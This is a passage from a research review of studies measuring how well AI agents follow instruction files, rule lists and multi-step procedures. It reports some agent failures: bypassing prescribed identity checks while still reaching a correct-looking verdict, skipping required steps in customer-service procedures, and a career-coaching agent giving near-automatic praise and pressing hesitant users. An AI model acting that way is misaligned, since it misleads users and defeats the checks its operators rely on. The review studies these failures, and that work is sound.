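Differences between kinds of rule were mostly uncertain. Rules about how to write code averaged 63.6% and rules about testing averaged 49.2%, the only difference that held up among rules with more commits. GitHub's Copilot averaged 66.0% and Claude Code 52.2%, but the two agents worked in different projects under different rules, so the gap may reflect the content of the rules.

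### Erratic and consistent failure

The two studies seem to disagree about how consistently agents follow a rule. McMillan's agent followed the same rule in one function and broke it in the next. In the GitHub projects, agents mostly appeared to follow a given rule either always or never.

Part of the difference comes from the unit each study scored. McMillan scored each function separately, while Voria and colleagues scored whole commits, so one lapse could make a whole commit a failure. For a rule about names, for example, every new name in the commit had to comply. If each of McMillan's sessions were scored as a whole in this way, the agent would appear to have almost never followed the marker rule on the three larger tasks, although it followed the rule in 45% to 73% of functions. The effect is probably weaker in the GitHub data, where the median commit changed only one file. Still, the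 37.3% of rules scored as "never" followed may include some that agents followed most of the time.

Other rules may never have reached the model. Voria and colleagues knew which version of a file was in the project at each commit, but not whether the harness had loaded it. If failure to load files were a major cause, the failures should cluster in particular files, where nearly every rule would fail except those that match what the agent does by default. The published results are grouped by type of rule and by agent, so they don't show whether failures cluster by file.

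If an agent never follows a rule, the first thing to check is whether the rule's text reaches the model, since more emphatic wording can't help a rule in a file that doesn't load. If the agent sometimes follows an unusual rule, the text is evidently reaching the model, and the problem lies in how the model applies it.

The two patterns also call for different tests. A rule that an agent never follows fails on the first attempt, so two or three trials of every rule will find most rules of this kind. Measuring how often an agent follows a rule that it obeys only sometimes takes the much larger numbers of trials discussed earlier. Voria and colleagues point out that, because adherence differs so much between rules, testing a few thoroughly reveals little about the rest.

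### Following the file and doing the task better

People often write instruction files to help an agent solve more problems. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the files do this and, separately, whether agents obey them. The study tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 problems from SWE-bench and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents worked with no file, with a file generated by a language model and, for the 138 tasks, with the developers' own file.

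The agents acted on the instruction files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. Projects that mention uv are also more likely to need it, which could explain part of this gap. But on the same tasks, agents used more project-specific tools, ran more tests and read more files with an instruction file than without one.

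This extra work did not clearly improve the agents' results. Generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the other tasks, and the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. All three changes were small enough to be chance. Generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%. The project overviews in many files did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, spent steps searching for the instruction file and rereading it, although its contents were already in the context window.

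A smaller experiment in July 2026 reached a similar conclusion with newer models. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects, in 288 runs. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without any instructions and 55.6% with the full AGENTS.md in its prompt. For Codex, the figures were 58.8% and 56.9%. The agents did no better when they could look up information in separate files as needed.

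Khatri examined several runs that had narrowly failed and found that the agents lacked skill rather than information. In one task, an agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that tried again after the login had failed. Knowing the project's conventions would not have prevented this mistake.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. According to Khatri's own simulation, it would have failed 43% of the time to detect even a true difference of 30 percentage points, and reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

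One project in this experiment shows how a rule can change the way an agent works without changing the result. Its AGENTS.md warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per run on average. With the warning in its prompt, it did so 2.44 times, and with the same text in a separate file, 1.67 times. Average working time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. This pattern is only suggestive, because Khatri found it after the experiment, it rests on a handful of tasks, and it did not appear with Codex.

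Agents' obedience to instruction files may help to explain why studies disagree about the files' effect on cost. Voria and colleagues cite work by Lulla and colleagues in which agents with an AGENTS.md file finished 28.6% faster, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files made the work more expensive. An obedient agent will take longer if the file asks for more testing, but will save time if the file warns about slow tests.

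Success rates are therefore a poor test of whether a procedural update worked. Like τ-bench, these benchmarks score only the end result.

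## How adherence falls as rules and text accumulate

McMillan's marker was a single rule, but most instruction files contain many, and people mostly change them by adding lines. An added line gives the model another rule to follow, lengthens the text it has to read, and changes where rules stand in the list. These three changes affect adherence differently, although people call all of them "a long prompt".

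### Following each rule and following all of them

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave ten models the same writing tasks with one to ten rules attached, such as "at least 400 words" or "exactly 2 bullet points". They chose rules that a single response could satisfy together, and used a program to check each one. They calculated a per-rule score, which is the adherence rate averaged over all the rules, and an all-rules rate, which is the share of responses that followed every rule.

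The table gives the per-rule score and the all-rules rate for five of the models. The last column is the per-rule score raised to the tenth power, which is what the all-rules rate would be if failures were independent and equally likely for each rule.

| Model | Per rule, one rule given | Per rule, ten given | All ten: measured | All ten: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 98% | 78% | 82% |
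| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 2% | 6% |

When the number of rules rose from one to ten, the share of rules GPT-4o followed fell by 9 percentage points, while the share of responses that followed every rule fell by 73. More than half of the 73-point fall occurs because the chances of following each rule multiply. If GPT-4o had kept following each rule 94% of the time, it would have followed all ten in 54% of responses. The rest comes from the drop in adherence to each rule.

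Harada and colleagues first forecast adherence to ten rules by multiplying the adherence rates for each rule given alone, and missed by 34 percentage points on average. Using the rates for the same rules given ten at a time reduced the error to 2 points. A simple curve (a logistic regression) based only on the number of rules did equally well, but was less accurate when it had to extrapolate. When fitted to responses with up to nine rules, it predicted the ten-rule results to within 3 points, but when fitted to responses with up to five, it was off by 15.

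Measured adherence also depends on how it is checked. With ten rules, the program found that GPT-4o had followed all of them in 21.3% of responses, while a second copy of GPT-4o, acting as judge, put the figure at 65.7%. With five rules the gap was smaller, with the program at 57.4% and the judge at 81.5%. A language model checking a long list of rules evidently misses violations, and misses more as the list grows.

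### What a score of zero means

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested up to 160 rules. Five models wrote short essays under five fixed rules (a word-count range, a paragraph count, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks), and the remaining rules required or banned particular words. The table shows the all-rules rate, based on 160 responses for each model and number of rules.

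| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 and 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% | 0% |

A model can have an all-rules rate of zero and still follow each rule most of the time, so this table doesn't show that models stop following instructions somewhere before 80 rules. Suppose a model follows each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time. It breaks about four rules in a typical response, and follows all 80 in only 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%, of its responses. Among 160 responses, about three would follow every rule, and there is a 7% chance that none would.

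The floor at 80 rules could also come from a single rule that models nearly always break. A model that always breaks one rule and follows the other 79 has an adherence rate of almost 99% and an all-rules rate of zero. In one of Eliav's checks, the floor also appeared when only the five fixed rules counted, so models were breaking at least one of those five in nearly every response. If they had followed each of the five 95% of the time, independently, they would have followed all five in 77% of responses. The word-count range is a likely candidate, since every required word makes it harder to keep an essay short.

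Only results for individual rules show whether a model breaks the same rule each time or a different few. A rule that it breaks every time needs to be reworded or dropped, but if the broken rules vary, the list is too long for the required reliability.

Presentation made little difference to the all-rules rates. Eliav wrote the same rules as a bulleted list, plain text, prose and a table, and placed them either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All combinations were at or near zero by 80 rules. Placement changed the per-rule scores at 160 rules, but the direction depended on the model. Moving the rules to the user's message raised Haiku's score by 6.6 points, lowered Gemini's by 8.7 and had no clear effect on Sonnet 5. Format mattered mainly for Gemini, which at 80 rules scored 15 points lower with a table than with plain text. The failed responses often contained fragments of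 the model's own rule-checking instead of the essay.

### Thousands of keywords or six formal requirements

The number of rules a model can follow depends so much on the kind of rule that no single limit applies to all of them. The best-known figures come from IFScale, which tests only whether models include required words. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words. When given 500, the best models included 68% of them. Scores declined in three ways as the number of words grew. Reasoning models such as o3 included nearly every word up to a certain number and then got worse quickly, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost much of its accuracy early.

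These results are now out of date. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test around May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize built a list of 10,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words when given 5,000, while Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of 2,000. With more than 5,000 words to include, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and returned little or no report.

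Arize concludes that a prompt with 2,000 instructions will probably work, but it acknowledges that its test only checks whether words are included, which undermines the conclusion. A missing word leaves the rest of a report intact, whereas an agent that skips one required approval can delete everything in an inbox. If every instruction must be followed, GPT-5.5 fails even this test, because including 99% of 5,000 words leaves out 50.

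When the rules are harder, models can fail to follow even a handful at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on combinations of one to twelve rules, drawn from 36 kinds that ranged from avoiding a given word to making each sentence longer than the last. GPT-5.5 followed every rule in at least half of its responses when given up to six rules, but not when given seven. Opus 4.7 fell below half at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

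Many of these rules are contrived, and on average the models followed even a single one only 71% of the time, so "six rules" is not a general limit, just as "5,000" is not. For three models, stray reasoning in the graded text may also have lowered the scores. The differences between kinds of rule are more informative. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule, and 90% of the time across prompts with one to twelve rules. When asked for an exact number of paragraphs, they complied 100% and 40% of the time, respectively. In general, adherence fell fastest for rules that a model has to keep track of while it writes, such as counts, and slowest for rules that it can satisfy at one point in the text.

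In Vasileva's headline results, models given eight rules followed each rule 41% of the time on average and all eight in 5.7% of responses. If each rule were followed independently 41% of the time, all eight would be followed in less than 0.1% of responses (0.41⁸). As with pass^k, the average hides large differences between models and between combinations of rules, and most of the fully correct responses must come from the favourable cases.

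### Whether rules interfere with each other

Adherence to each individual rule also falls as rules are added, and multiplication doesn't explain this. The usual explanation is interference, where one rule makes another harder to follow. Studies differ on how common interference is, largely because they selected their rules differently.

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, combined rules at random and left contradictions in, because nobody removes them from real prompts either. With one rule, three models followed it about 96% of the time. With twenty rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. In one response to eight rules, GPT-5-mini obeyed a rule to answer in JSON, a strict data format. That made it impossible to follow four other rules, including those requiring a heading and all lowercase letters.

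The researchers then tested all 231 pairs of rules. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Of the remaining 216 pairs, the researchers report that about 12% failed together significantly more often than the separate failure rates predicted. For example, the models never combined exactly five bullet points with a section on assumptions, although the two rules are compatible. The 12% figure is uncertain and lies slightly outside its reported confidence interval (4.6% to 11.6%). The pattern of clashes was only loosely similar across the three models.

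The steep fall at twenty rules comes partly from the experiment's design. The rules were drawn from a pool of only 22, so nearly every set of twenty contained several pairs that could not both be followed, and no model could have scored 100%. The ranking of the models may also reflect which rule each model broke when two conflicted. The rule requiring valid JSON conflicted with nine others, so a model that followed it lost far more points than one that ignored it.

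Vasileva reached the opposite conclusion, that failures simply accumulate. Among 601 pairs of rules, the average correlation between failures was 0.067, where 0 means no connection and 1 means the two rules always fail together. The few strong correlations were between rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule about sentence count.

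This is good evidence against widespread clashes between particular pairs of rules, but Vasileva had already removed incompatible combinations, including about 98% of those with twelve rules. The lack of correlation also doesn't rule out more general interference. If every added rule makes all the others slightly harder to follow, failures can still be independent of each other at any given number of rules. Something like this seems to have happened, since adherence to each rule fell from about 71% with one rule to about 41% with eight, although the individual rules were no harder on average.

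Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, also tested up to ten rules, and they name growing tension and conflict between rules as an important cause of the decline. Conflicts can be hard to see in advance. In a programming test by Harada and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code to 79 characters 97% of the time when this was the only rule, but 2% of the time alongside five others. One of the five required the notice of the MIT licence, a standard text for open-source software. The longest line of the notice usually has 78 characters, and turning it into a Python comment adds two more. If this is the cause, each rule was easy to follow by itself, but following both required a line break that the model didn't add.

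### Attempts to measure a capacity

Kutomanov's word-replacement rules avoid such clashes by design, because each rule concerns different words of a meaningless text. This should make it possible to measure how many rules a model can handle, but the two papers that tried define the limit differently.

In October 2026, Kutomanov defined instruction capacity as the number of word-replacement rules at which the share of correct replacements falls to 95%. For GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the capacity was 37 to 38 rules when few words needed replacing and 18 to 19 when every word did. In November, Kutomanov lowered the threshold to 50% and measured seven models in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026). Their capacities ranged from 10 rules to 36.4 for GPT-4o mini.

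The two figures for GPT-4o mini conflict. The first has the model still making 95% of replacements correctly at about 37 rules, while the second has it making only half correctly at about 36. The November analysis counted errors differently, separating wrong replacements from cases where the model had lost its place in the text. It also allowed the variation between requests to change with the load. Under that assumption, results at the 95% threshold became unstable. One related capacity, for the length of the answer, came out at either 5,071 words or 1.9 words, depending on how many rules the calculation assumed. Results at the 50% threshold don't have this problem, but Kutomanov acknowledges that a model that is right half the time is far from useful.

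These experiments are useful mainly because they varied the number of rules, the length of the text and a rule's position in the list independently, and less for the capacities they measured. More rules lowered the share of correct replacements in five of the seven models and made little difference in the other two within the tested range. Longer text lowered the share in six models, and a later position in the list lowered it in all seven. So the three effects are distinct, at least on an artificial task.

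### How much other text matters

Most research on long inputs tests whether a model can find a fact, which is easier to score than whether it follows a rule. In "Lost in the Middle", a well-known early paper from 2023 that Kutomanov reviews, Liu and colleagues gave models a set of documents and a question that one of the documents answered. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last and dropped when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 was more accurate with no documents (56.1%) than with the right one in the middle.

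Newer models remain accurate with much more text. In a second experiment, Eliav filled the context window with an invented encyclopedia of solar systems, guilds and creatures and asked five models about single entries. Up to 64,000 tokens (more than 1,000 entries), all five answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 38% correctly when the entries were in plain text, but 82% to 87% in the other formats. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 answered 67% to 87% correctly, depending on the format, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed above 90%.

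In the longest texts, the models declined to answer more often, but they didn't invent facts. When a question contained a false claim about an entry, Haiku gave no answer in 90% of cases at 128,000 tokens but always answered at 2,000. With one format at 512,000 tokens, three quarters of Sonnet 5's errors were statements that it had too little information.

These results probably overstate how well models follow rules in long texts. A question about the star of the Flasb system contains the name the model has to look for, but an agent about to delete an email gets no question pointing it to its instructions on deletion. The NoLiMa benchmark comes closer to this situation because its questions share no keywords with the passages that answer them. According to Kutomanov's review, GPT-4o's accuracy on it fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and 11 of 13 models lost more than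 half their accuracy. Those models are now old, and the newest ones may do much better, but they will probably still find a named fact more easily than they recognise an unnamed one.

One proposed cause is that attention gets spread across too many tokens. A model uses attention to weigh each earlier token when it computes the next one. The weights add up to 1, so the average token gets less weight in a longer text. Kutomanov cites work by Gong and Zhang, who trained small models on a memory task and found that attention became more dispersed as the models had to remember further back. This shows that dispersion and difficulty rise together in small models, but not that dispersion causes large models to break rules. A low average weight also doesn't matter if a model can concentrate on the token it needs, and the near-perfect recall at 64,000 tokens shows that current models often can.

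Competition between similar items has somewhat better support. Kutomanov's review also describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of changing values and had to report the latest value of each item. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two items to below 5% with 46. Text length can't explain the decline because it was held constant. But the task tested recall of values rather than adherence to rules, so it supports interference between rules only by analogy.

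### Where a rule stands in the list

People usually add new rules at the bottom, so it matters whether models neglect the end of a list. They don't seem to when the list is short. Vasileva tested up to twelve rules in random order and found almost no connection between a rule's position and adherence. In IFScale, errors were spread evenly when there were few required words. At 150 to 200 words, models missed words late in the list noticeably more often than words near the start. With still longer lists, the errors evened out again because the models were missing words everywhere.

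Jaroslawicz and colleagues call this a bias towards earlier instructions, and Kutomanov's seven models had the same bias. But in an experiment by Li and colleagues that Kutomanov cites, some older models favoured the later words of a list. In a file of ordinary size, moving a rule to the top is easy to try, but the evidence gives little reason to expect it to help much.

### Why a longer file did not weaken McMillan's marker

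McMillan found no effect when a file grew from 25 to 500 lines, which seems to conflict with these results. Part of the explanation is that McMillan scored only one rule. If every rule keeps the same adherence rate as the file grows, a test of any single rule shows no change, even though the chance of the agent following all the rules at once falls steeply.

The added text was also small by current standards. A 500-line file is typically several thousand tokens, and Eliav's models had no trouble finding facts in 64,000. The marker was also easy to combine with other rules, because a short comment above a function doesn't use up a word limit or dictate a format, so few other instructions could conflict with it.

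A drop of a few percentage points, which McMillan's experiment could have missed, can still matter a lot. By the formula pⁿ, if adherence to each of 20 independent rules falls from 99% to 95%, the chance of following all of them falls by more than half.

Someone who adds a twenty-first rule will naturally test whether the agent follows it. That test can pass even if the agent now follows the other twenty slightly less reliably and is worse overall, so the old rules need to be retested together with the new one.

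## Why procedures with steps, conditions or judgement are harder than single rules

In most of those tests, every rule applies to the same response, and a model can satisfy them in any order. The rules in a procedure apply at different moments, and whether one applies often depends on what happened earlier. An agent has to notice that the procedure has started, keep the steps in order, remember a step that falls due later and take the right branch. Some steps also call for judgement about manner, such as how hard to press a customer. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) argue in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* that agents fail at long tasks mostly because they lose track of prerequisites and order, and less because they lack knowledge.

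### A refund procedure and five ways to break it

Suppose a shop adds this invented procedure to the system prompt of its customer-service agent:

1. When a customer wants their money back, look up the order.
2. Check that the item arrived within the last 30 days.
3. Offer store credit once, without pressing.
4. If the customer declines, state the refund amount and get a clear yes.
5. Issue the refund.
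6. Before the conversation ends, tell the customer when the money will arrive.

Exception: if the item arrived damaged, skip step 3.

The harness records every message and tool call. The table shows where each kind of failure would appear in that record for a customer who is entitled to a refund.

| Failure | What the record shows | Final database |
|---|---|---|
| Missed trigger | The customer writes "this kettle isn't for me, what can you do?" and the agent gives tips on using it, without looking up the order | No refund |
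| Wrong order | The refund command comes before the customer's yes | Correct refund |
| Forgotten later step | Steps 1 to 5 are all present, but the conversation ends without a date | Correct refund |
| Wrong branch | The customer mentions a cracked lid, and the agent still offers store credit | Correct refund, if the customer declines the credit |
| Wrong manner | The agent offers credit only once, but adds that refunds are slow and most people regret them | Correct refund |

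A test that looks only at the final database would reliably catch just the missed trigger. A simple program could find the wrong order by comparing the positions of two entries. A checker can find the wrong branch only if it knows that a cracked lid counts as damage, and someone has to read the messages to find the wrong manner.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of a similar procedure, in which the agent had to offer an extension and then a service credit before it could pay a refund. The customer declined the extension and asked for the money. The test covered three ways of organising the agent and its tools, with 30 trials of each, and the record contained the credit offer in 20, 14 and 20 trials. The differences could be due to chance, but agents left out the step in at least a third of trials under each arrangement. Anyone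 who didn't know the company's policy could reasonably pay the refund at once, so the written step has to override a sensible default.

### Right outcomes reached the wrong way

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents reach the right result while breaking the procedure. It used 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking and insurance, with required steps drawn from real regulations. For example, a bank that wants written confirmation of a disputed payment must tell the customer so and give an address. Seven models each handled every task once with a simulated customer. A program checked the final result and rules about order and permission, and a language model judged requirements that depend on meaning, such as not making misleading promises.

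The agents reached the right outcome in 69% of the 840 runs, but also met every process requirement in only 14%. The best model, GLM-5.1, did both in 22% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 21%. In banking, 94% of runs reached the right outcome, but only 6% also followed the process. As with any all-rules rate, a run fails if it misses a single requirement.

Ordinary code missed most of the failures. Of the 466 runs with a right outcome but a faulty process, the judge alone rejected 329, the program alone rejected 38, and both rejected the other 99. The result therefore depends heavily on the judge. Yu and colleagues compared its verdicts with an expert's on 120 runs, and the reported rates imply that the expert passed 27 and the judge 33. So the judge doesn't seem to have been too strict overall, although the researchers had used the same runs to refine it. A newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, gave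 almost the same overall rate.

The harness also submitted an action only after the customer had confirmed it, so the agents were not responsible for following the most obvious ordering rule. Of the 137 runs that the program rejected, 47 (about a third) broke one ordering rule for insurance.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) reports a similar result for the telecom tasks in τ²-Bench. Two of its researchers wrote a checklist for each task. The checklists covered identifying the customer, diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it, getting consent, making corrections in the right order and checking the result. A standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting achieved the right outcome and passed every check in 17.5% of 160 runs.

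### Keeping to the steps

Companies call a written procedure of this kind a standard operating procedure. For *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) used a language model and human reviewers to write such procedures for ten industries, with more than 1,800 tasks and simulated tools. They scored only the final answer, and the two types of agent they tested averaged 27% and 48% correct. When the toolset contained many unnecessary tools, the agents picked a wrong one nearly every time.

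Scores have risen considerably since then. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, ran a larger version of the benchmark with four open-weight models, which anyone can download. They counted an answer only if the agent had also called at least half of the tools that the procedure required. With the whole procedure in the system prompt, Kimi K2.5 succeeded in 85.5% of runs and Ministral 3 8B, a small model, in 61.0%.

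Part of the rise comes from better-written procedures. Schabert and Peters had rewritten each one to name the exact tool for every step, state the thresholds for decisions and cover unusual cases. In a separate comparison, this rewriting raised DeepSeek V3.2's share of correct answers from 61% to 83%. In early experiments, adding only emphatic keywords such as "MUST" made almost no difference.

The clearer text also made it easier to skip required steps. The share of DeepSeek's correct answers that came from runs using fewer than half of the required tools rose from 0.3% with the original wording to 5.1% with the new wording. In one domain, verifying the identity of businesses, the four models bypassed the prescribed checks in 31% to 49% of their correct answers. An agent that has the thresholds in its prompt can sometimes infer the verdict from the details of the case without doing the checks,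 which defeats the purpose of a verification procedure.

Schabert and Peters also tried giving the agents one step at a time. Ministral's score rose by 6.5 points, mostly because it skipped the procedure less often, so keeping track of a long text was part of its problem. The larger models did not improve significantly on this score, and their share of correct answers, whether or not they did the required work, fell by 2.5 to 4.7 points. The average score fell by 22 points in video classification, a procedure with many branches, where an agent may need to see later steps to make the right choice. This method also shortened the instructions and added some advice, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three changes.

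Calling half of the tools is a lenient standard that ignores order. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark later renamed SOPBench, was stricter. Its program checked that every required verification came before the action that depended on it, so an agent that skipped a verification but guessed correctly still failed. GPT-4o passed 69% of the 663 tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49%. Agents did worse when the conditions were more complicated and when users tried to talk them out of a rule. The reasoning model o1 passed 92% of the healthcare tasks, compared with GPT-4o's 74%, which suggests that the extra reasoning helped with order, although these models are old.

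### Taking the right branch

On AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark of long instructions for agents, the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, according to Schabert and Peters. A substantial share of the failures on conditional rules came from misjudging whether the condition held, rather than carrying out the action wrongly. FlowBench, a 2024 benchmark, gave agents written workflows in several formats and tested how well they planned with them.

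Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SOP-Maze*, described the mistakes in more detail. Their 397 tasks came from 23 procedures in use at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, with an average length of about 5,000 tokens. The best of 18 models got only about a third of the tasks right. Its score was higher, at 46 out of 100, because a wrong answer in the right format earned a fifth of the credit.

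Models did much worse on wide procedures, where each decision has many options, than on deep ones, which have long chains of steps. The top model averaged 32 on wide procedures and 64 on deep ones, though the two groups contain different tasks, so width may not fully explain the gap. Models mostly chose the wrong option in wide procedures, while in deep ones they often skipped steps, and their written reasoning showed them treating unmet conditions as met. In the refund example, an agent might treat "I suppose I'd like the money" as the clear yes that step 4 requires.

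One procedure told models to follow step 9, an exception, whenever steps 3 and 9 both applied, but they tended to follow step 3, the more general rule. The refund exception for damaged goods has the same structure. Models also missed changes during a conversation. One customer threatened to file a complaint but ended with "I'll let it slide this time", and models still recorded a complaint. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the kinds of mistake are a useful guide to what to test.

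### Remembering a step that falls due later

By the time step 6 of the refund procedure applies, the agent has finished the work the customer asked for. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested a simpler version of this problem. Mittal gave three models a writing task with one formatting rule, such as using only capital letters or ending with a given phrase. He then added another task to the same prompt, such as answering a trivia question, doing some arithmetic or summarising an article, and used a program to check whether the whole response followed the rule.

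Adherence fell in all 18 combinations of model and added job, by 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points in the results table, though the abstract gives a range of 2% to 21%. The type of rule mattered more than the model. When the added job was one arithmetic problem, adherence to a required ending fell by 50 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 points for each of the other two models. Adherence to a ban on commas fell only for DeepSeek, by 11 points, and adherence to bans on particular words did not fall for any model. Each type of rule had only six test items, so the figure of 50 is very uncertain.

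Mittal suggests that a ban holds because the model can apply it at every token, whereas it can act on a required ending only at one point, long after the instruction. Bans on words are also easy to satisfy by accident, since most texts wouldn't contain the forbidden word anyway.

Many of these failures look less like forgetting when one reads the responses. One prompt asked for a rap song ending in "Peace!", with no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary, and the program counted this as a failure. Mittal sorted 187 failures by hand and found that in 169 of them the model followed the rule in one part of the response but not in another. In such cases the model may have taken the rule to cover only the first task. A procedure can be ambiguous in the same way. If a customer asks about a second order after the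 refund, "before the conversation ends" could mean now or later.

Adherence recovered to between 90% and 100% with the paper's remedy, but most of that recovery probably came from changes other than the closing reminder. The prompt put the rule at the top under a capitalised label and ended with a general reminder to follow all the formatting instructions, without repeating the rule itself. It also dropped the original writing task, which left the model with less to do and removed the doubt about which task the rule covered. In a smaller experiment that compared prompts differing only in the reminder, the reminder raised the share of responses that followed every rule by 1.7 to 5.8 points on average, and in some conditions that share fell.

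### Rules about manner and what happens when someone revises them

Few studies show what happens to a deployed agent's behaviour after someone rewrites its prompt. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper that appeared in September 2026, is one. It covers an agent that helped young adults think about their careers. The agent ran on GPT-4o in both rounds of a randomised trial that compared it with a written questionnaire. Between the rounds, the trial team rewrote the system prompt because participants had found the agent repetitive.

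The researchers analysed all 17,930 messages from 185 people's conversations with the agent. Two people coded a sample of 200 messages for features such as praise, advice and challenge, meaning a doubt that the participant hadn't raised. The researchers then checked language models against the human coders and used the models to code the rest.

| Behaviour | First prompt | Second prompt | Result in first round | Result in second round |
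|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies | Avoid long responses | One or two sentences | 24% had at most two sentences | 72% |
| Advice | Offer suggestions | Not mentioned | 20% of replies | 8% |
| Praise | Don't overdo it | Don't praise automatically | 84% of replies | 52% |
| Gentle challenge | Not mentioned | Asked for | 1.1% of replies | 1.2% |
| Several questions in one reply | Forbidden | Not mentioned | 39% of replies | 42% |
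| Scripted ending | Required | Required | 97% of sessions | 98% |

The agent's replies became much shorter once the prompt specified a number, and advice became rarer once the prompt no longer included a request for it. Praise fell too, but the agent still praised people in half its replies. This praise was close to automatic, since it appeared about equally often whether people were exploring options, describing a setback or giving a minimal answer. About 40% of the praise in the human-coded sample was brief openers such as "Great". The request for gentle challenge had no visible effect, and 55% of participants in the second round received no challenge in any session.

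Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that an observer can check from the text, and none about manner. However, two rules that can be checked by counting also failed. The agent asked several questions at once in 39% of replies, although the prompt forbade it, and only 7% of first-round sessions reached the required minimum of 15 responses from the participant. An easily checked rule makes failures visible but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The drop in praise also suggests that a firmer rule about manner may have had some effect.

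A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the participants changed along with the prompt, from students in the first round to a national sample in the second. The new prompt also changed many instructions at once. The new participants or the other instructions could have caused part of the differences in the table. The finding on challenge is the hardest to attribute to the change of participants, which would have had to cancel out the instruction's effect almost exactly. But the human coders agreed only weakly on what counted as a challenge, and their definition excluded questions about worries that participants had raised themselves, though a prompt writer might call some of those questions gently challenging. All of these results come from one 2025 model, and newer models may follow rules about manner better.

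Following the prompt was not always good for the participants. Under the prompt, the agent had to get a decision at set points, such as a choice of career goal, and it almost always asked again when people hesitated. In the second round, participants who received more of these demands ended up with more doubt about their career plans, even after the researchers accounted for their initial doubt. This was the only one of 32 such associations that survived correction for multiple testing. The association may partly run the other way, because undecided people gave the agent more reason to ask again.

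In the second round, 82% of replies early in a session kept to the two-sentence limit, but only 62% did after the fifteenth turn. The agent did worst in the activity that asked participants for three concrete steps with four details each, where it often asked several questions and demanded a commitment in one reply.

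## How adherence changes during a long session

The career agent's replies grew longer as its sessions went on, and McMillan's agent marked fewer functions later in a session. A rule given at the start can lose influence as more text separates it from the current action, and as later messages and replies set other patterns that the model follows. In a very long session, compaction can also remove the rule or change its meaning.

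### Early evidence of drift

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. For example, one had to reply in French and the other had to be joyful. To test a chatbot at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's latest message with a set question, and a program scored the answer. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also gradually adopted its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

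Li and colleagues suspected that drift occurs because the model pays less attention to the system prompt. In the part of a smaller model that they plotted, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost flat while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, when the partner's text arrived. Length alone doesn't explain this pattern, because evenly spread attention would thin out with every new token. They call their explanation a hypothesis because they showed only that the loss of attention and drift occur together.

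### Failing to use a rule and being unable to follow it

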